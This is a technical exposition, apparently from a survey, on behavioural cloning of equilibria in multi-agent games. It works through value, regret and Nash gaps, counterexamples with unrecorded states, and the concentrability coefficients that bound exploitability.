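The factor n reflects a real risk when one player's mistake can hurt everyone. If ten robots are carrying a table and each has a 1% chance of a wrong action at each step, at least one of them errs in 9.6% of steps, close to the 10% that simple addition gives. If only one robot is a copy and the other nine are the original experts, the factor disappears, because the experts' policies are fixed and the copy faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

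Matching occupancies saves one factor of the effective horizon for a single agent, and with several agents it also removes the factor n. Bergerault and colleagues note that if the copies' joint state-action occupancy is within ε_ρ of the experts' in L1 distance, the value gap is at most ε_ρ/(1−γ).

The derivation of the nε bound assumed that the experts randomise independently. Consider a one-shot game in which two players each choose left or right and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The expert pair uses a shared signal and always matches, half the time on left and half the time on right. Each player viewed alone goes left half the time, and behavioural cloning can learn that perfectly, so ε = 0. But independent copies have no shared signal:

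| Outcome | Experts | Independent copies |
|---|---|---|
| Both left | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both right | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One left, one right | 0 | 0.50 |

The copies fail to match half the time and earn 0.5 instead of 1, although nε is zero. Each copy reproduces its own expert's distribution exactly, but the joint distributions are an L1 distance of 1 apart. A Nash equilibrium is a product policy by definition, so the bound holds for experts at an equilibrium. Teams of people, however, often coordinate through signals that the recordings leave out. If the recordings include the signal in the state, the experts act independently given the state, and separate copies are enough.

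Joint cloning is another remedy. Tang and colleagues fit one policy that maps each state to a distribution over joint actions. This turns the problem into single-agent cloning, with a value gap of order εH², where ε is now the joint error. At run time, a mediator must draw the joint action and give each player its part. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of players. Ten players with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions, compared with 30 individual ones. Game theorists call this growth the curse of multi-agents, and Viano and colleagues avoid learning features of joint actions because of it.

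The independent copies in this example have a Nash gap of zero. When the partner goes left half the time, left and right both earn 0.5, so neither player can gain by changing. Copying turned a good equilibrium into a worse one, and of the two gaps, only the value gap measures that loss.

### Matching pennies

In the opposite case, copies do well against each other but badly against an opponent who adapts. This happens in matching pennies even without the extra Δ from the first section. Player 1 wins 1 on a match and loses 1 otherwise. At the equilibrium, both players show heads half the time and each has an expected payoff of 0.

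If both copies show heads with probability 0.55, the coins match with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Player 1 then earns 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01 per round and player 2 loses the same amount, so the value gap is 0.01.

An opponent who knows the bias does much better. Player 1 can always show heads against the copy of player 2, which wins an average of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 per round. Player 2 can win the same amount by always showing tails against the copy of player 1. Over 100 rounds, the copy of player 2 has an expected loss of 1 against the copy of player 1 and 10 against an opponent who adapts.

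The Nash gap is calculated from how much each player can gain over its current payoff. Player 1 goes from 0.01 to 0.1, a gain of 0.09, and player 2 goes from −0.01 to 0.1, a gain of 0.11. The Nash gap is 0.11 if defined as the maximum of these gains and 0.20 if defined as their sum.

As the copies improve, the loss to an adapting opponent grows relative to the loss between copies. If both copies show heads with probability ½ + d, play between them shifts the value by 4d², while an opponent can win 2d from either one. Cutting the bias to a tenth therefore cuts the loss between copies to a hundredth, but the loss to an adapting opponent only to a tenth. At the equilibrium each player is indifferent between heads and tails, so one player's bias does not change the value unless the other player is also biased. Two copies with small errors are only slightly biased, whereas a best responder always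 plays the same side. Testing copies against each other is therefore a poor way to find this kind of weakness.

### A guarantee for two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the Nash gap limits what either copy can lose to any opponent. Let v be the value of the game to player 1 at equilibrium. Freihaut and colleagues note that the value is unique in these games, even if there are several equilibria. An equilibrium policy μ for player 1 earns at least v whatever player 2 does, and an equilibrium policy ν for player 2 holds player 1 to at most v. Call the Nash gap in its sum form G, and insert v:

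G = [ max over μ′ of V(μ′, ν̂) − v ] + [ v − min over ν′ of V(μ̂, ν′) ].

The first bracket cannot be negative, because player 1 could choose the equilibrium policy μ and earn at least v. Neither can the second, because player 2 could choose ν and hold player 1 to at most v. Two non-negative numbers that add up to G are each at most G. Hence, for every opponent policy ν′,

V(μ̂, ν′) ≥ v − G,

and by the same argument the copy of player 2 never concedes more than v + G. In matching pennies each bracket is 0.1 and G is 0.2.

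If a paper reports the maximum g instead of the sum, the guarantee is v − 2g, because the sum can be twice the maximum. The factor of 2 is necessary, as a small example shows. Player 1 can play safe and earn 0, or blunder and lose 0.5 against one reply and 1 against another. The value of the game is 0. Suppose the copy of player 1 blunders and the copy of player 2 gives the milder reply. Player 1 could gain 0.5 by playing safe, and player 2 could gain 0.5 by switching replies, so g = 0.5. But the copy of player 1 loses 1, or 2g, against an opponent who gives the harsher reply.

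The guarantee holds for each copy separately, so a designer can enter one of them in a match against a stranger. It also holds whichever equilibrium the expert was playing. However, it is relative to v, which may be bad. The first player can force a win at Connect Four, as Viano and colleagues mention, so a copy that moves second can have no exploitable weakness and still lose every game against a perfect first player. A small Nash gap also doesn't ensure large wins against weak opponents. For example, a copy that shows heads exactly half the time breaks even against someone who always shows tails.

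### Losses the Nash gap does not limit

The proof relied on one player's loss being the other's gain. In a general-sum game, a player can hurt another without gaining anything. Suppose one driver can block a junction without changing their own payoff, but doing so makes the other driver lose 1. A pair of policies in which nobody blocks has a Nash gap of zero, since blocking brings no gain, yet the other driver still loses 1 if the first blocks out of spite or by accident.

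The Nash gap also measures only what one player can gain by deviating alone. In one three-player game, each player picks red or blue. If exactly two pick red, each takes 1 from the third, and otherwise nothing happens. When all three pick blue, a single player who switches to red gains nothing, so the Nash gap is zero. If two players switch together, they gain 1 each and the third loses 2. The payoffs always add up to zero, so the two-player guarantee does not extend even to zero-sum games with three players.

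In a cooperative game, a copy can depend completely on having the partner it was trained with. For example, in a game where two players must choose the same side, one pair of copies may always go left and another always go right. Each pair has a Nash gap of zero, but a player from one pair never matches a player from the other. This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, because each policy in a pair with a zero gap guarantees the value of the game by itself.

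### What a deviating player gains

To find out why cloning can control the value gap and still leave copies exploitable, Tang and colleagues split the gain from deviating into three terms. Let φ be a deviation by player i, and write Vᵢ(π, φ) for what i earns by deviating while the others follow π. Then

Vᵢ(π̂, φ) − Vᵢ(π̂) =
 [ Vᵢ(π̂, φ) − Vᵢ(π, φ) ]  (term I)
 + [ Vᵢ(π, φ) − Vᵢ(π) ]  (term II)
 + [ Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(π̂) ]  (term III).

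The intermediate quantities cancel, so this is an identity. Term III is player i's value gap when everyone follows the copies. Term II is what the same deviation would have gained against the experts. The learner cannot influence this term, and it is never positive if the experts are at an equilibrium. Term I is the difference in player i's value between making that deviation against the copies and making it against the experts.

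The table gives the three terms for the games worked through so far. In the three-state game from the first section, player 2 deviates by steering play to s₃, where the copy of player 1 has no recorded actions to imitate, so it guesses.

| Game and deviation | Term I | Term II | Term III | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right: one player always goes left | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Matching pennies: player 2 always shows tails | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
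| Three-state game: player 2 goes to s₃ | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |

In the left-or-right game, all of the copies' loss is in term III, and no deviation recovers it. In the other two games, nearly all of the gain from deviating comes from term I, but more data would help only in matching pennies. That game has a single state, so the recordings cover everything a deviating player can do, and term I is no larger than the cloning error of 0.1. In the three-state game, term I stays at 0.60 however many recordings the learner has.

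Term I satisfies nearly the same inequality as term III. Player i uses the same policy on both sides of the comparison, so the performance difference lemma bounds term I by the other players' cloning error times 1/(1−γ)². But that error is averaged over the states reached when i deviates against the experts, whereas behavioural cloning reduces the error over states reached when nobody deviates. Cloning therefore controls term III, but controls term I only to the extent that the two sets of states overlap.

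In zero-sum games, term III drops out of the sum over players, because what one player loses when copies replace experts the other player gains. Freihaut and colleagues use this in their analysis of behavioural cloning. Writing μ\* for the best response to ν̂ and ν\* for the best response to μ̂, they start from

G ≤ [ V(μ\*, ν̂) − V(μ\*, ν) ] + [ V(μ, ν\*) − V(μ̂, ν\*) ].

Each bracket compares a copy with its expert against the same deviating opponent, so each is an instance of term I. The rest of term II is never positive at an equilibrium, which is why the line is an inequality. This bound does not depend on the value gap.

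### When matching regret also matches value

Tang and colleagues proved that a learner with a zero regret gap also has a zero value gap, provided that the regret gap is zero for every possible reward function and that players may use every possible deviation. For any state s and joint action a, the proof uses a reward function under which every player loses 1 whenever a occurs in s and receives nothing otherwise. Over H steps the copies lose H·ρ̂(s, a), where ρ̂ is their average occupancy. Any one player can avoid this loss by never taking its own part of a in s. The copies' regret is therefore H·ρ̂(s, a), and the experts' regret is H·ρ(s, a), where ρ is the experts' average occupancy.

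If the regret gap is at most zero for every such reward, the copies visit no state-action pair more often than the experts. Both sets of visit frequencies add up to 1, so they must be equal, and the value gap is therefore zero.

The result fails if the regret gap is zero only for the true rewards. Tang and colleagues give a one-shot game in which two players each earn 1 if both choose a₁, 2 if both choose a₂, and 0 if they differ. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. If the experts always choose a₂ and the copies always choose a₁, neither pair has any regret, but the copies each earn 1 less. In a third equilibrium, each player independently chooses a₁ two-thirds of the time, and copies that play it each earn only ⅔ on average. A learner can therefore recover an equilibrium of a general-sum game without recovering the one the experts played.

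Two-player zero-sum games are an exception. By the guarantee above, V(μ̂, ν̂) lies between v − G and v + G, so the value gap is at most the Nash gap in its sum form, even for a single reward function. A small value gap does not guarantee a small regret gap in any of these settings, and the next section gives a game in which copies match the experts' occupancy exactly and still have a large regret gap.

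Regret also defines the target for players who coordinate through a mediator. A joint policy is an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium if its regret is at most ε, where players may deviate by any rule that maps the state and their own recommendation to an action. Here ε is a tolerance for regret, not a cloning error. The pair that always matches on left or right has zero regret. With two possible recommendations, a player has four deterministic rules: obeying earns 1, always going left or always going right earns 0.5, and always doing the opposite earns 0. A player told to go left knows that its partner was told the same, so disobeying never increases its payoff. With a product policy, a player's recommendation carries no information about what the others will do, and a correlated equilibrium of that form is a Nash equilibrium.

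Tang and colleagues show that if the experts' regret is at most δ₁ and the regret gap is at most δ₂, the copies' regret is at most δ₁ + δ₂, so the copies form a (δ₁ + δ₂)-approximate correlated equilibrium. For example, suppose drivers could save at most one minute by ignoring the old version of a navigation app. If the new version has a regret gap of two minutes, no driver can save more than three minutes by ignoring it. A value gap of two minutes would only limit how much longer the journeys take when every driver follows the new version.

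## Why an exact copy of observed play can still be exploited

Suppose a designer has unlimited recordings of an equilibrium, and the copied policies reproduce the recorded play perfectly. The cloning error and the value gap are then zero, and the copies visit every state as often as the experts did. Even so, a player who deviates from the copied policy may gain almost the maximum the game allows.

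The argument has four premises:

1. An equilibrium depends partly on what players would do in off-path states. Some players stay on the expert's path only because the others would respond to a deviation in a way that removes the gain.
2. The recordings contain no actions from those states, however many recordings there are, so the copies' behaviour there comes from a guess.
3. A single player can reach some of those states by changing only its own actions.
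4. The right response there depends on facts that the recordings do not contain, and a wrong response can affect rewards for the rest of the episode.

If all four hold, some player can gain an amount proportional to H by deviating from the copies, and more recordings will not reduce this gain.

This rules out a kind of guarantee that single-agent theory provides. The εH² bound on the value gap falls to zero along with the imitation error. Bergerault and colleagues call a bound on the Nash gap "consistent" if it does the same, but no Nash gap bound that depends only on the cloning error and the horizon can be consistent in every game.

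The argument does not apply to every game. Premise 2 fails in matching pennies, which has only one state, and premise 4 fails in the original three-state game when Δ is small.

### A branch the experts never take

Tang and colleagues proved the result with a two-player game in which both players always receive the same reward. Each player has three actions, a₁, a₂ and a₃, but their choices matter only in the states s₀ and s₁. Play starts in s₀. These are the transitions that matter:

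| State | Actions | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | Player 1 plays a₂ and player 2 plays a₁ | s₁ |
| s₀ | Anything else | s₂ |
| s₁ | Player 1 plays a₂ and player 2 plays a₁ | s₃ |
| s₁ | Player 2 plays a₃, whatever player 1 does | s₄ |
| s₂, s₄, s₆, … | Anything | The next even-numbered state |
| s₃, s₅, s₇, … | Anything | The next odd-numbered state |

Both players earn 1 in each of the states s₃, s₅, …, s₂ₕ₋₃ (where h stands for the horizon H) and nothing anywhere else.

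The experts both play a₁ in s₀, so play runs through s₂, s₄, s₆ and so on, and both get zero reward. In s₁ they would both play a₃. These strategies form an equilibrium. Player 1 can move play to s₁ by switching to a₂, but player 2 would then play a₃, which leads to s₄ and zero reward. Player 2 cannot reach s₁ alone, because player 1 must play a₂ to get there.

If the copies match the experts everywhere except in s₁, where both copies play a₁, their occupancy measure is identical to the experts' because the experts never visit s₁. But player 1 can deviate by playing a₂ in both s₀ and s₁, which takes the game through s₀, s₁, s₃, s₅ and so on. The reward is 0 in the first two steps and 1 in each of the remaining H − 2 steps. With H = 100, player 1 gains 98 by deviating from the copies and would gain nothing by deviating from the experts, so the regret gap is 98. In the three-term split from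 the previous section, all 98 belongs to term I, the difference between making the same deviation against the copies and against the experts.

This shows only that one copy is exploitable. A copy that happened to play a₃ in s₁ would be safe. To cover every possible learner, we can compare three versions of the game that differ only in which of player 2's actions in s₁ allows the game to reach s₃. All three produce the same recordings, so the learner must use the same policy in each. Its probabilities for the three actions add up to 1, so in at least one version the copy plays the dangerous action at least a third of the time. Player 1 can then gain at least a third of 98, or about 33. A better learning algorithm could not avoid this, because the recordings don't show which action is dangerous.

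The players in this example share all rewards, so player 1's deviation also earns player 2 an extra 98, and nobody is worse off. The experts were stuck in a poor equilibrium, and the faulty copy lets one player escape from it. The regret gap is still the right measure for a mediator who needs people to follow recommendations. But the game does not show that a perfect copy can lose heavily to an opponent. Showing that would require a game whose players have opposing interests.

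### A zero-sum game where a simulator does not help

Freihaut and colleagues gave such a game in 2025. They also strengthened the result by letting the learner know all the transition probabilities, as it would with a perfect simulator, in addition to having unlimited recordings.

In the three-action version, both experts play their third action in s₀. This leads to a path on which neither player wins or loses anything. If either player does anything else in s₀, play moves to s₁, where each player has one safe action. If at least one of them plays it, neither wins or loses anything from then on. If both play unsafe actions, one of them loses 1 to the other at every remaining step. When the third action is the safe one for both, player 1's reward per step after s₁ is:

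| | Player 2: b₁ | Player 2: b₂ | Player 2: b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: a₁ | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Player 1: a₂ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Player 1: a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The experts would both play the safe action in s₁, so neither can gain by going there.

Again there are three versions of the game, one for each choice of safe action, and the recordings are the same in all of them. Whatever the copy of player 1 does in s₁, in at least one version it plays the safe action no more than a third of the time. Player 2 can move play to s₁ and choose the reply that beats both unsafe actions, which is b₂ in the table. The copy of player 1 then loses at least ⅔ per step on average, from the third step onwards. With a discount factor γ, the total is at least

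⅔ · (γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + …) = ⅔ · γ²/(1−γ),

which is about 65 when γ = 0.99. At the equilibrium, player 1 would have lost nothing.

Freihaut and colleagues state a larger bound of 1/(1−γ), which would be 100 here. They get this by adding the losses of the two copies, counting every unsafe action as fully exploitable, and leaving out the discount on the first two steps. A copy that randomises can lose less than that. However, the loss of player 1's copy alone is enough to show that exploitability grows in proportion to the effective horizon.

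Giving the learner the transitions doesn't help here because the nine pairs of actions in s₁ lead to nine different states, none of which appears in any recording. The learner can predict exactly where each pair leads, but it has no information about which of those states are bad for which player.

Comparing the two constructions, Freihaut and colleagues point out that the same knowledge solves the problem in Tang and colleagues' game. The learner knows that if player 2 plays a₃ in s₁, play moves to s₄ whatever player 1 does. Every recording includes s₄, so the learner also knows how the experts behave from there on. A cautious learner would therefore pick a₃, as the expert would have done, and the Nash gap would be zero. A learner can follow the rule "return to familiar states as soon as possible" without knowing the rewards, but the rule only works if the game offers a way back that the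 deviating player cannot block.

In the single-agent case, enough data removes the loss even if the learner does not know the transitions. But in this zero-sum game, a loss proportional to the effective horizon remains even with unlimited data and a perfect simulator. To remove this loss, the learner would need either the rewards, which would let it solve the game without imitating anyone, or an expert who answers questions about s₁.

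### When exact matching is enough

The two counterexamples depend on states that the experts never visit. Bergerault and colleagues proved that if the experts visit every state with positive probability and the copies have the same state-action occupancy, the Nash gap is zero.

As the first section noted, two policies with the same occupancy choose actions with the same probabilities in every state they visit. The reason is that, wherever μ(s) is positive,

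π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / μ(s).

If μ(s) is positive in every state, the copies are identical to the experts and inherit the equilibrium.

Matching only the states is not enough, even if the experts visit all of them. Some imitation methods match only states because their demonstrations show where the expert went but not which actions it took. Bergerault and colleagues give an example with two players, two actions and three states, in which the players again share all rewards. Each episode starts in a random state. The experts always play a₁, which takes them through the three states equally often and earns each ⅔ per step on average. If one player chooses a₁ and the other a₂, they each lose 1 at every step.

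Suppose the copy of player 1 always plays a₁ and the copy of player 2 always plays a₂. They also visit the three states equally often, so their state occupancy is exactly the same as the experts'. Their rewards are very different:

| γ = 0.9 | Experts | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in each state | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Reward per step | ⅔ | −1 |
| Total discounted reward | 6.7 | −10 |

Player 2 can undo the whole loss by switching to a₁, so the Nash gap is at least 16.7, out of a possible 20. The copies take wrong actions in states that the experts visit all the time, not in off-path states, so the value gap is also 16.7. Recording the actions would prevent this failure.

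### Chance moves

Unvisited states might seem to arise only because these games are small and deterministic. Randomness from dice, shuffled cards, sensor noise or unpredictable traffic could eventually push the experts into every state, and the positive result would then apply.

However, randomness in the environment does not necessarily lead to the states that matter. Shuffling a deck puts every hand into the recordings, but if the experts never make a certain bet, the recordings will not show how they would respond to it. Freihaut and colleagues describe data where some states have zero probability as the realistic setting, and criticise earlier guarantees for assuming otherwise.

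Even when chance reaches every state, exact matching is possible only in the limit of infinite data. With a finite dataset, rare states cause nearly the same trouble as unvisited ones. Suppose that in Tang and colleagues' game, chance sends one episode in 500 from s₀ to s₁ regardless of what the players do. There is then an 82% chance that none of 100 recorded episodes includes s₁, in which case the copies will choose actions uniformly at random there. Because the experts spend so little time in s₁, this adds only about 0.00003 to the cloning error, measured as an L1 distance. But player 1 can still gain about 33 by going to s₁ in every episode.

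With 10,000 recordings, about 20 would include s₁ and the problem would disappear. Longer games can require an impractical amount of data. Suppose the experts reach some state only if one player makes 20 fifty-fifty choices in one particular way. That state will appear in about one recording in a million, but the player can reach it every time by making those choices on purpose. Tang and colleagues note that the factor by which rare states inflate their bound can grow exponentially with the horizon. If every state has some chance of appearing in the recordings, avoiding the problem is therefore possible with enough data. The next section uses the concentrability coefficient to examine how much is enough.

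### Recordings of several equilibria

A game can have many equilibria, and some may pass through states that others avoid. Recordings from several equilibria might therefore cover states that recordings from one would miss. Freihaut and colleagues suggest this as a possible remedy, and their zero-sum game shows how it can work. Both experts would play safe in s₁, so neither loses anything by going there, and visiting s₁ regularly is also an equilibrium. If each expert splits its choices in s₀ evenly between its second and third actions, only a quarter of episodes take the original path. The other three quarters go through s₁, where the recordings show the safe actions.

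They tested this on a simplified version of the game with γ = 0.9, averaging over 1,000 runs. Cloning failed when the experts always took the original path. When the experts mixed the two equilibria evenly, the cloned policy's exploitability fell as the dataset grew. The two groups of experts were equally good players and would have behaved identically in s₁, so they differed only in whether they visited it.

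The remedy has two weaknesses. First, the designer usually cannot control which equilibria the experts play, and Freihaut and colleagues consider the assumption rarely realistic. Second, in some games, such as the three-state game from the first section, every equilibrium avoids the same states. In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium policy of one player is a best response to any equilibrium policy of the other. Expert player 1 would win 0.2 in s₃, so no equilibrium policy of player 2 ever leads there, and recordings of every equilibrium would still not include it. In their later paper on that game, Freihaut and colleagues proved that the loss from such states can also grow with the horizon, even though an opponent can cause it only by making a move that would fail against the expert.

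Outside zero-sum games, combining equilibria can make the copies worse. In the left-or-right game from the previous section, "both always go left" and "both always go right" are both equilibria that earn 1. If half the recordings come from each, separate copies again earn only 0.5. This problem does not arise in zero-sum games because their equilibria form a convex set, so a mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium.

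### Matching by adversarial training

Adversarial imitation has a better bound than cloning for a single agent, so one might expect the same advantage in games.

But its training objective has the same flaw. As Bergerault and colleagues explain, the standard method minimises a distance between the state-action occupancies of the learner and the expert, with a bonus for randomness. In Tang and colleagues' game, the exploitable copy already has exactly the expert's occupancy. A classifier could not tell the two apart better than chance, so it would provide no signal for the learner to change. The bonus for randomness also counts only the states the learner visits, so it has no effect on states the learner never reaches.

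Running the policy in the environment doesn't reveal the problem either. When every player follows the copies, play never enters s₁, where the learner is vulnerable. The designer could program one player to deviate during training and see how the copy acts in s₁, but would have no expert behaviour in s₁ to compare it with.

Tang and colleagues also compared cloning with inverse reinforcement learning in games where the experts visit every state. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for rewards that distinguish the experts from the learner and trains the learner on them. Its bound on the value gap grows with H, while the bound for cloning grows with H². Both methods have the same bound on the regret gap up to constants, including the penalty for rarely visited states. Practice in the environment corrects drift caused by the learner's own mistakes, but it does not correct errors in states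 that another player chooses to reach.

Existing experiments provide little evidence on whether adversarial methods do better in practice. Viano and colleagues identify only one earlier deep-learning study that explicitly uses demonstrations from a Nash equilibrium, by Jiaming Song and colleagues, who extended adversarial imitation to several agents. The study's analysis assumes that the game has a single equilibrium, and its experiments measured how much reward the learned policies earned, not how much a deviating player could gain. The exploitable copies in both of this section's main counterexamples would have scored perfectly on that measure.

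## How much the data must cover before cloning is safe

The concentrability coefficient measures how many more recordings cloning needs when the experts rarely visit some states. It is the largest ratio between how often a deviation visits a state and how often that state appears in the data. Multiplying it by the cloning error gives an upper bound on the Nash gap. Researchers have proposed several versions that differ in which deviations they include.

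### From cloning error to Nash gap

In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut and colleagues proved the bound for two-player zero-sum games. The proof starts from the earlier bound on the Nash gap G, written as a sum of one error term per player. The same steps bound both terms, so it is enough to follow player 2's, which is V(μ\*, ν̂) − V(μ\*, ν). Here ν is the expert, ν̂ is the copy and μ\* is player 1's best response to the copy.

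Let e(s) be the L1 distance between the copy of player 2 and its expert in state s. Let d(s) be the occupancy when both experts play, and d′(s) the occupancy when player 1 switches to μ\* while player 2 is still the expert. By the performance difference lemma, player 2's term is at most

1/(1−γ)² · Σₛ d′(s) e(s).

This sum is a cloning error, but it averages over the states that a best response visits, and the recordings come from the states that the experts visit. The next step, a change of measure, rewrites it in terms of d:

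Σₛ d′(s) e(s) = Σₛ [ d′(s)/d(s) ] · d(s) e(s) ≤ C₂ · Σₛ d(s) e(s) ≤ C₂ε,

where C₂ is the largest value of d′(s)/d(s) in any state. With C₁ for the same ratio when player 2 deviates, the result is

G ≤ (C₁ + C₂) · ε/(1−γ)².

Suppose the experts reach some state in one episode out of 1,000, and the copy plays only actions the experts never take there. Its L1 error in that state is 2, the maximum, but the state adds only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 to the average error at that step. An opponent who can reach the state in every episode raises the average to 2. The opponent reaches the state 1,000 times as often as the experts do, and 1,000 × 0.002 = 2, so the change of measure is tight in this case. If the same average error of 0.002 were spread evenly over all states, the error would be 0.002 whichever states the opponent reached. A designer who knows only the average error cannot tell these two cases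 apart.

To relate the bound to the number of recordings N, consider a state that occurs about N·d(s) times in the data. The observed action frequencies there are off by about √(|A|/(N·d(s))), where |A| is the number of actions. Weighting by d(s) and adding up over |S| states gives an average error of at most about √(|S||A|/N). With constants and logarithms restored, Freihaut and colleagues' theorem states that, with probability at least 1−δ,

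G ≤ C · 8/(1−γ)² · √( |S||A| log²(2|S|/δ) / N ),

where C = C₁ + C₂ and |A| is the larger of the two players' action counts.

The theorem's constants make its bound too pessimistic for planning. In a game with 72 states, four actions per player, γ = 0.9 and the smallest possible C, which is 2, the largest possible Nash gap is 20. The theorem requires about 47 billion recordings to guarantee a gap of at most 1 with 95% confidence. The formula is more useful for showing how the requirement grows. Halving the acceptable gap or doubling C quadruples the number of recordings.

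With more than two players, or when the players' rewards do not cancel out, the sum also includes the value gap. This gap requires no extra coverage because it depends only on errors in states that the experts visit.

### Covering every state

Tang and colleagues use a simpler condition. They assume that the experts spend at least a fraction β of their time in every state. A deviation can spend at most all of its time in one state, so the ratio is at most 1/β.

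Under this condition they proved that joint cloning has a regret gap of order

εuH/β.

Here ε is the joint cloning error, and the recoverability constant u is the largest loss that one wrong joint action can cause if the other players then follow the experts. Tang and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight. They modified the game in which experts never visit s₁ so that it meets the coverage condition. The regret gap in the modified game is of the same order as the bound, so a better analysis of joint cloning could not remove the factor 1/β.

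The factor 1/β is at least the number of states, because the fractions of time spent in each state add up to 1. With ε = 0.001, u = 1 and H = 100, the bound would be of order 0.1 without this factor. In a game with 1,000 states, the factor raises the bound to at least order 100, while the largest possible loss is 200.

Tang and colleagues also propose MALICE, an algorithm whose bound does not contain 1/β. It weights each recorded state by how much more often players reach it under a deviation than the experts do, and minimises the weighted error under the worst deviation. If that error is ε, the regret gap is of order εuH. A state that the experts reach once in 1,000 episodes can count 1,000 times as much as it would without weighting, which makes a small network fit it at the expense of common states.

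However, reweighting adds no information. If the policy has a separate table entry for each state, changing a state's weight does not change which entry best fits the recordings, so the copy stays the same. The improvement in the formula comes partly from measuring ε in a way that makes a small ε harder to achieve. MALICE also has to go through every possible deviation, and their number grows exponentially with the number of states.

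### Which deviations to include

Bounding the Nash gap does not require the data to visit every state at some minimum rate. Some states may be reachable only if both players leave the experts' path, so a player who deviates alone cannot exploit a mistake there. The ratios C₁ and C₂ exclude such states because each is calculated with one player always following the expert.

But C₁ and C₂ involve best responses to the copies, which a designer cannot know before making the copies. Freihaut and colleagues consider two substitutes that depend only on the game and the data. One, here called C_eq, uses best responses to the experts. The other, C_max, uses best responses to every possible policy, so it covers any copy the learner produces. The table gives their values for the three-state game from the first section when the data are recordings of the expert pair.

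| Coefficient | What the data must cover | Three-state game |
|---|---|---|
| C_eq | States reached by best responses to the experts | 1 |
| C_max | States reached by best responses to any policy | Infinite |
| 1/β | Every state | Infinite |

Each coefficient is at least as large as the one above it. (The first of the two 2025 papers adds the two players' ratios and the second takes the larger, as in the table. The difference is at most a factor of 2.)

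With enough data, cloning succeeds if C_max is finite. In the worst case, success is impossible unless C_eq is finite. In the zero-sum game of the previous section, moving to s₁ does not lower a deviating player's payoff against the experts, so it counts as a best response and C_eq is infinite. No method that learns from recordings succeeds in every version of that game.

This left open whether a finite C_eq might also be enough, and there is a reasonable argument that it should be. A rational opponent would not make the moves that an equilibrium policy punishes. If the data cover every move that a rational opponent might make against the experts, then only an irrational opponent would enter the missing states. In their first paper, Freihaut and colleagues expected cloning to work well when each expert is the only best response to the other, because the ratios then equal 1.

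### A move that the expert would punish

This argument fails in the three-state game. No best response to the experts, who would punish that move, enters s₃, so C_eq is 1. But a copy that acts arbitrarily in s₃ may not punish it, so an opponent who studies the copy can still gain by entering.

The game is also a counterexample to the first paper's remark that the coefficient for the copies approaches C_eq as the data grow. The remark would be true if the copies approached the experts in every state, but the copy of player 1 never improves in s₃, so player 2's best response to it still differs from the best response to the expert.

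Freihaut and colleagues conclude in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* that C_eq cannot replace C_max. They state that for every method that learns from recordings alone, there is a game with finite C_eq and infinite C_max in which the method's Nash gap is at least (H−1)/60. The gap grows with the horizon because play stays in the unrecorded part of the game for the remaining H−1 steps.

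Their proof needs a small repair. It uses the near-even version of Matching Pennies in s₃ and measures how far the copy falls short of equilibrium play once the game reaches s₃. But a copy that guesses evenly never earns less than 0 in that version, and player 2 already gets 0 by staying away, so player 2 gains nothing by going to s₃.

The simplified payoffs from the first section avoid this problem. In one version of the game, player 1 wins 0.2 per step in s₃ with a₁ and loses 1 with a₂. In the other, the two actions swap roles. The recordings are the same in both versions, so the learner must use the same copy in both. Whatever it plays, its average payoffs per step in the two versions add up to 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so in at least one version it loses 0.4 or more at each of the H−1 steps. Over 100 steps it loses at least 39.6, while an expert in the same position would have won 19.8.

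Freihaut and colleagues also varied the coverage in an experiment with different payoffs. In s₃, player 1 wins 1 by playing a₁, whatever player 2 does. Playing a₂ earns 0 against b₁ and loses 12 against b₂. An expert always plays a₁, so player 2 would lose 1 by going to s₃. A copy that chooses between a₁ and a₂ with equal probability loses 5.5 on average when player 2 plays b₂.

Expert player 2 never goes to s₃, so recordings include it only if they are deliberately made to, for example by starting some episodes there. Let ρ be the share of recordings that visit s₃. One such recording is enough to learn the expert's action there, because the expert always plays the same one. Player 2's gain is 5.5 before the first such recording and 0 after it, so the average gain after n recordings is 5.5 · (1−ρ)ⁿ.

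| Share of recordings that visit s₃ | C_eq | C_max | Average gain for player 2 after 10 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 4 | 0.3 |
| None | 1 | Infinite | 5.5 |

As recordings shift from s₃ to s₂, C_eq improves but the copy gets worse. Freihaut and colleagues report C_eq as 2 throughout, but the table uses the formula in their proof, which is 1 divided by the share of recordings that visit s₂. Their curves, averaged over 100 runs, also follow C_max. The runs simulate how long it takes to get a recording of s₃, so the experiment illustrates the theory but does not independently test it.

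### How many recordings a finite coefficient requires

When C_max is finite, Freihaut and colleagues give a lower bound on the data as well. For any method that learns from recordings alone, there is a game in which a Nash gap of at most G requires a number of recordings of order

C_max/G².

The 1/G² comes from having to tell two similar games apart. In the near-even Matching Pennies, player 1 at equilibrium chooses the action with the extra payoff Δ with probability 2/(4+Δ), which is 0.488 if Δ = 0.1 and 0.476 if Δ = 0.2. A learner that has seen the expert play in s₃ about 1,900 times estimates this probability with a standard error as large as the difference between the two values, so it still cannot reliably tell which game it is in. If only one recording in 1,000 visits s₃, collecting that many examples takes about 1.9 million recordings. Halving Δ in both games halves the loss from confusing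 them and quadruples the number of examples needed to tell them apart.

The payoffs in this proof also need adjusting so that s₂ gives player 1 a slightly lower payoff than equilibrium play in s₃. Player 2 then still prefers s₂ against the expert, but almost any error by the copy in s₃ makes it profitable for player 2 to enter s₃.

Solving the cloning theorem for N gives an upper bound of order

C²|S||A| / ((1−γ)⁴G²),

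up to logarithms. The two bounds agree on 1/G², and for this reason Freihaut and colleagues call behavioural cloning rate-optimal. No other method that uses only recordings can need fewer of them by more than a factor that is independent of G. The bounds disagree on coverage, because the upper bound contains C_max squared and the lower bound only C_max. A table in the first paper lists the first power for cloning, but the theorem in the same paper implies the square.

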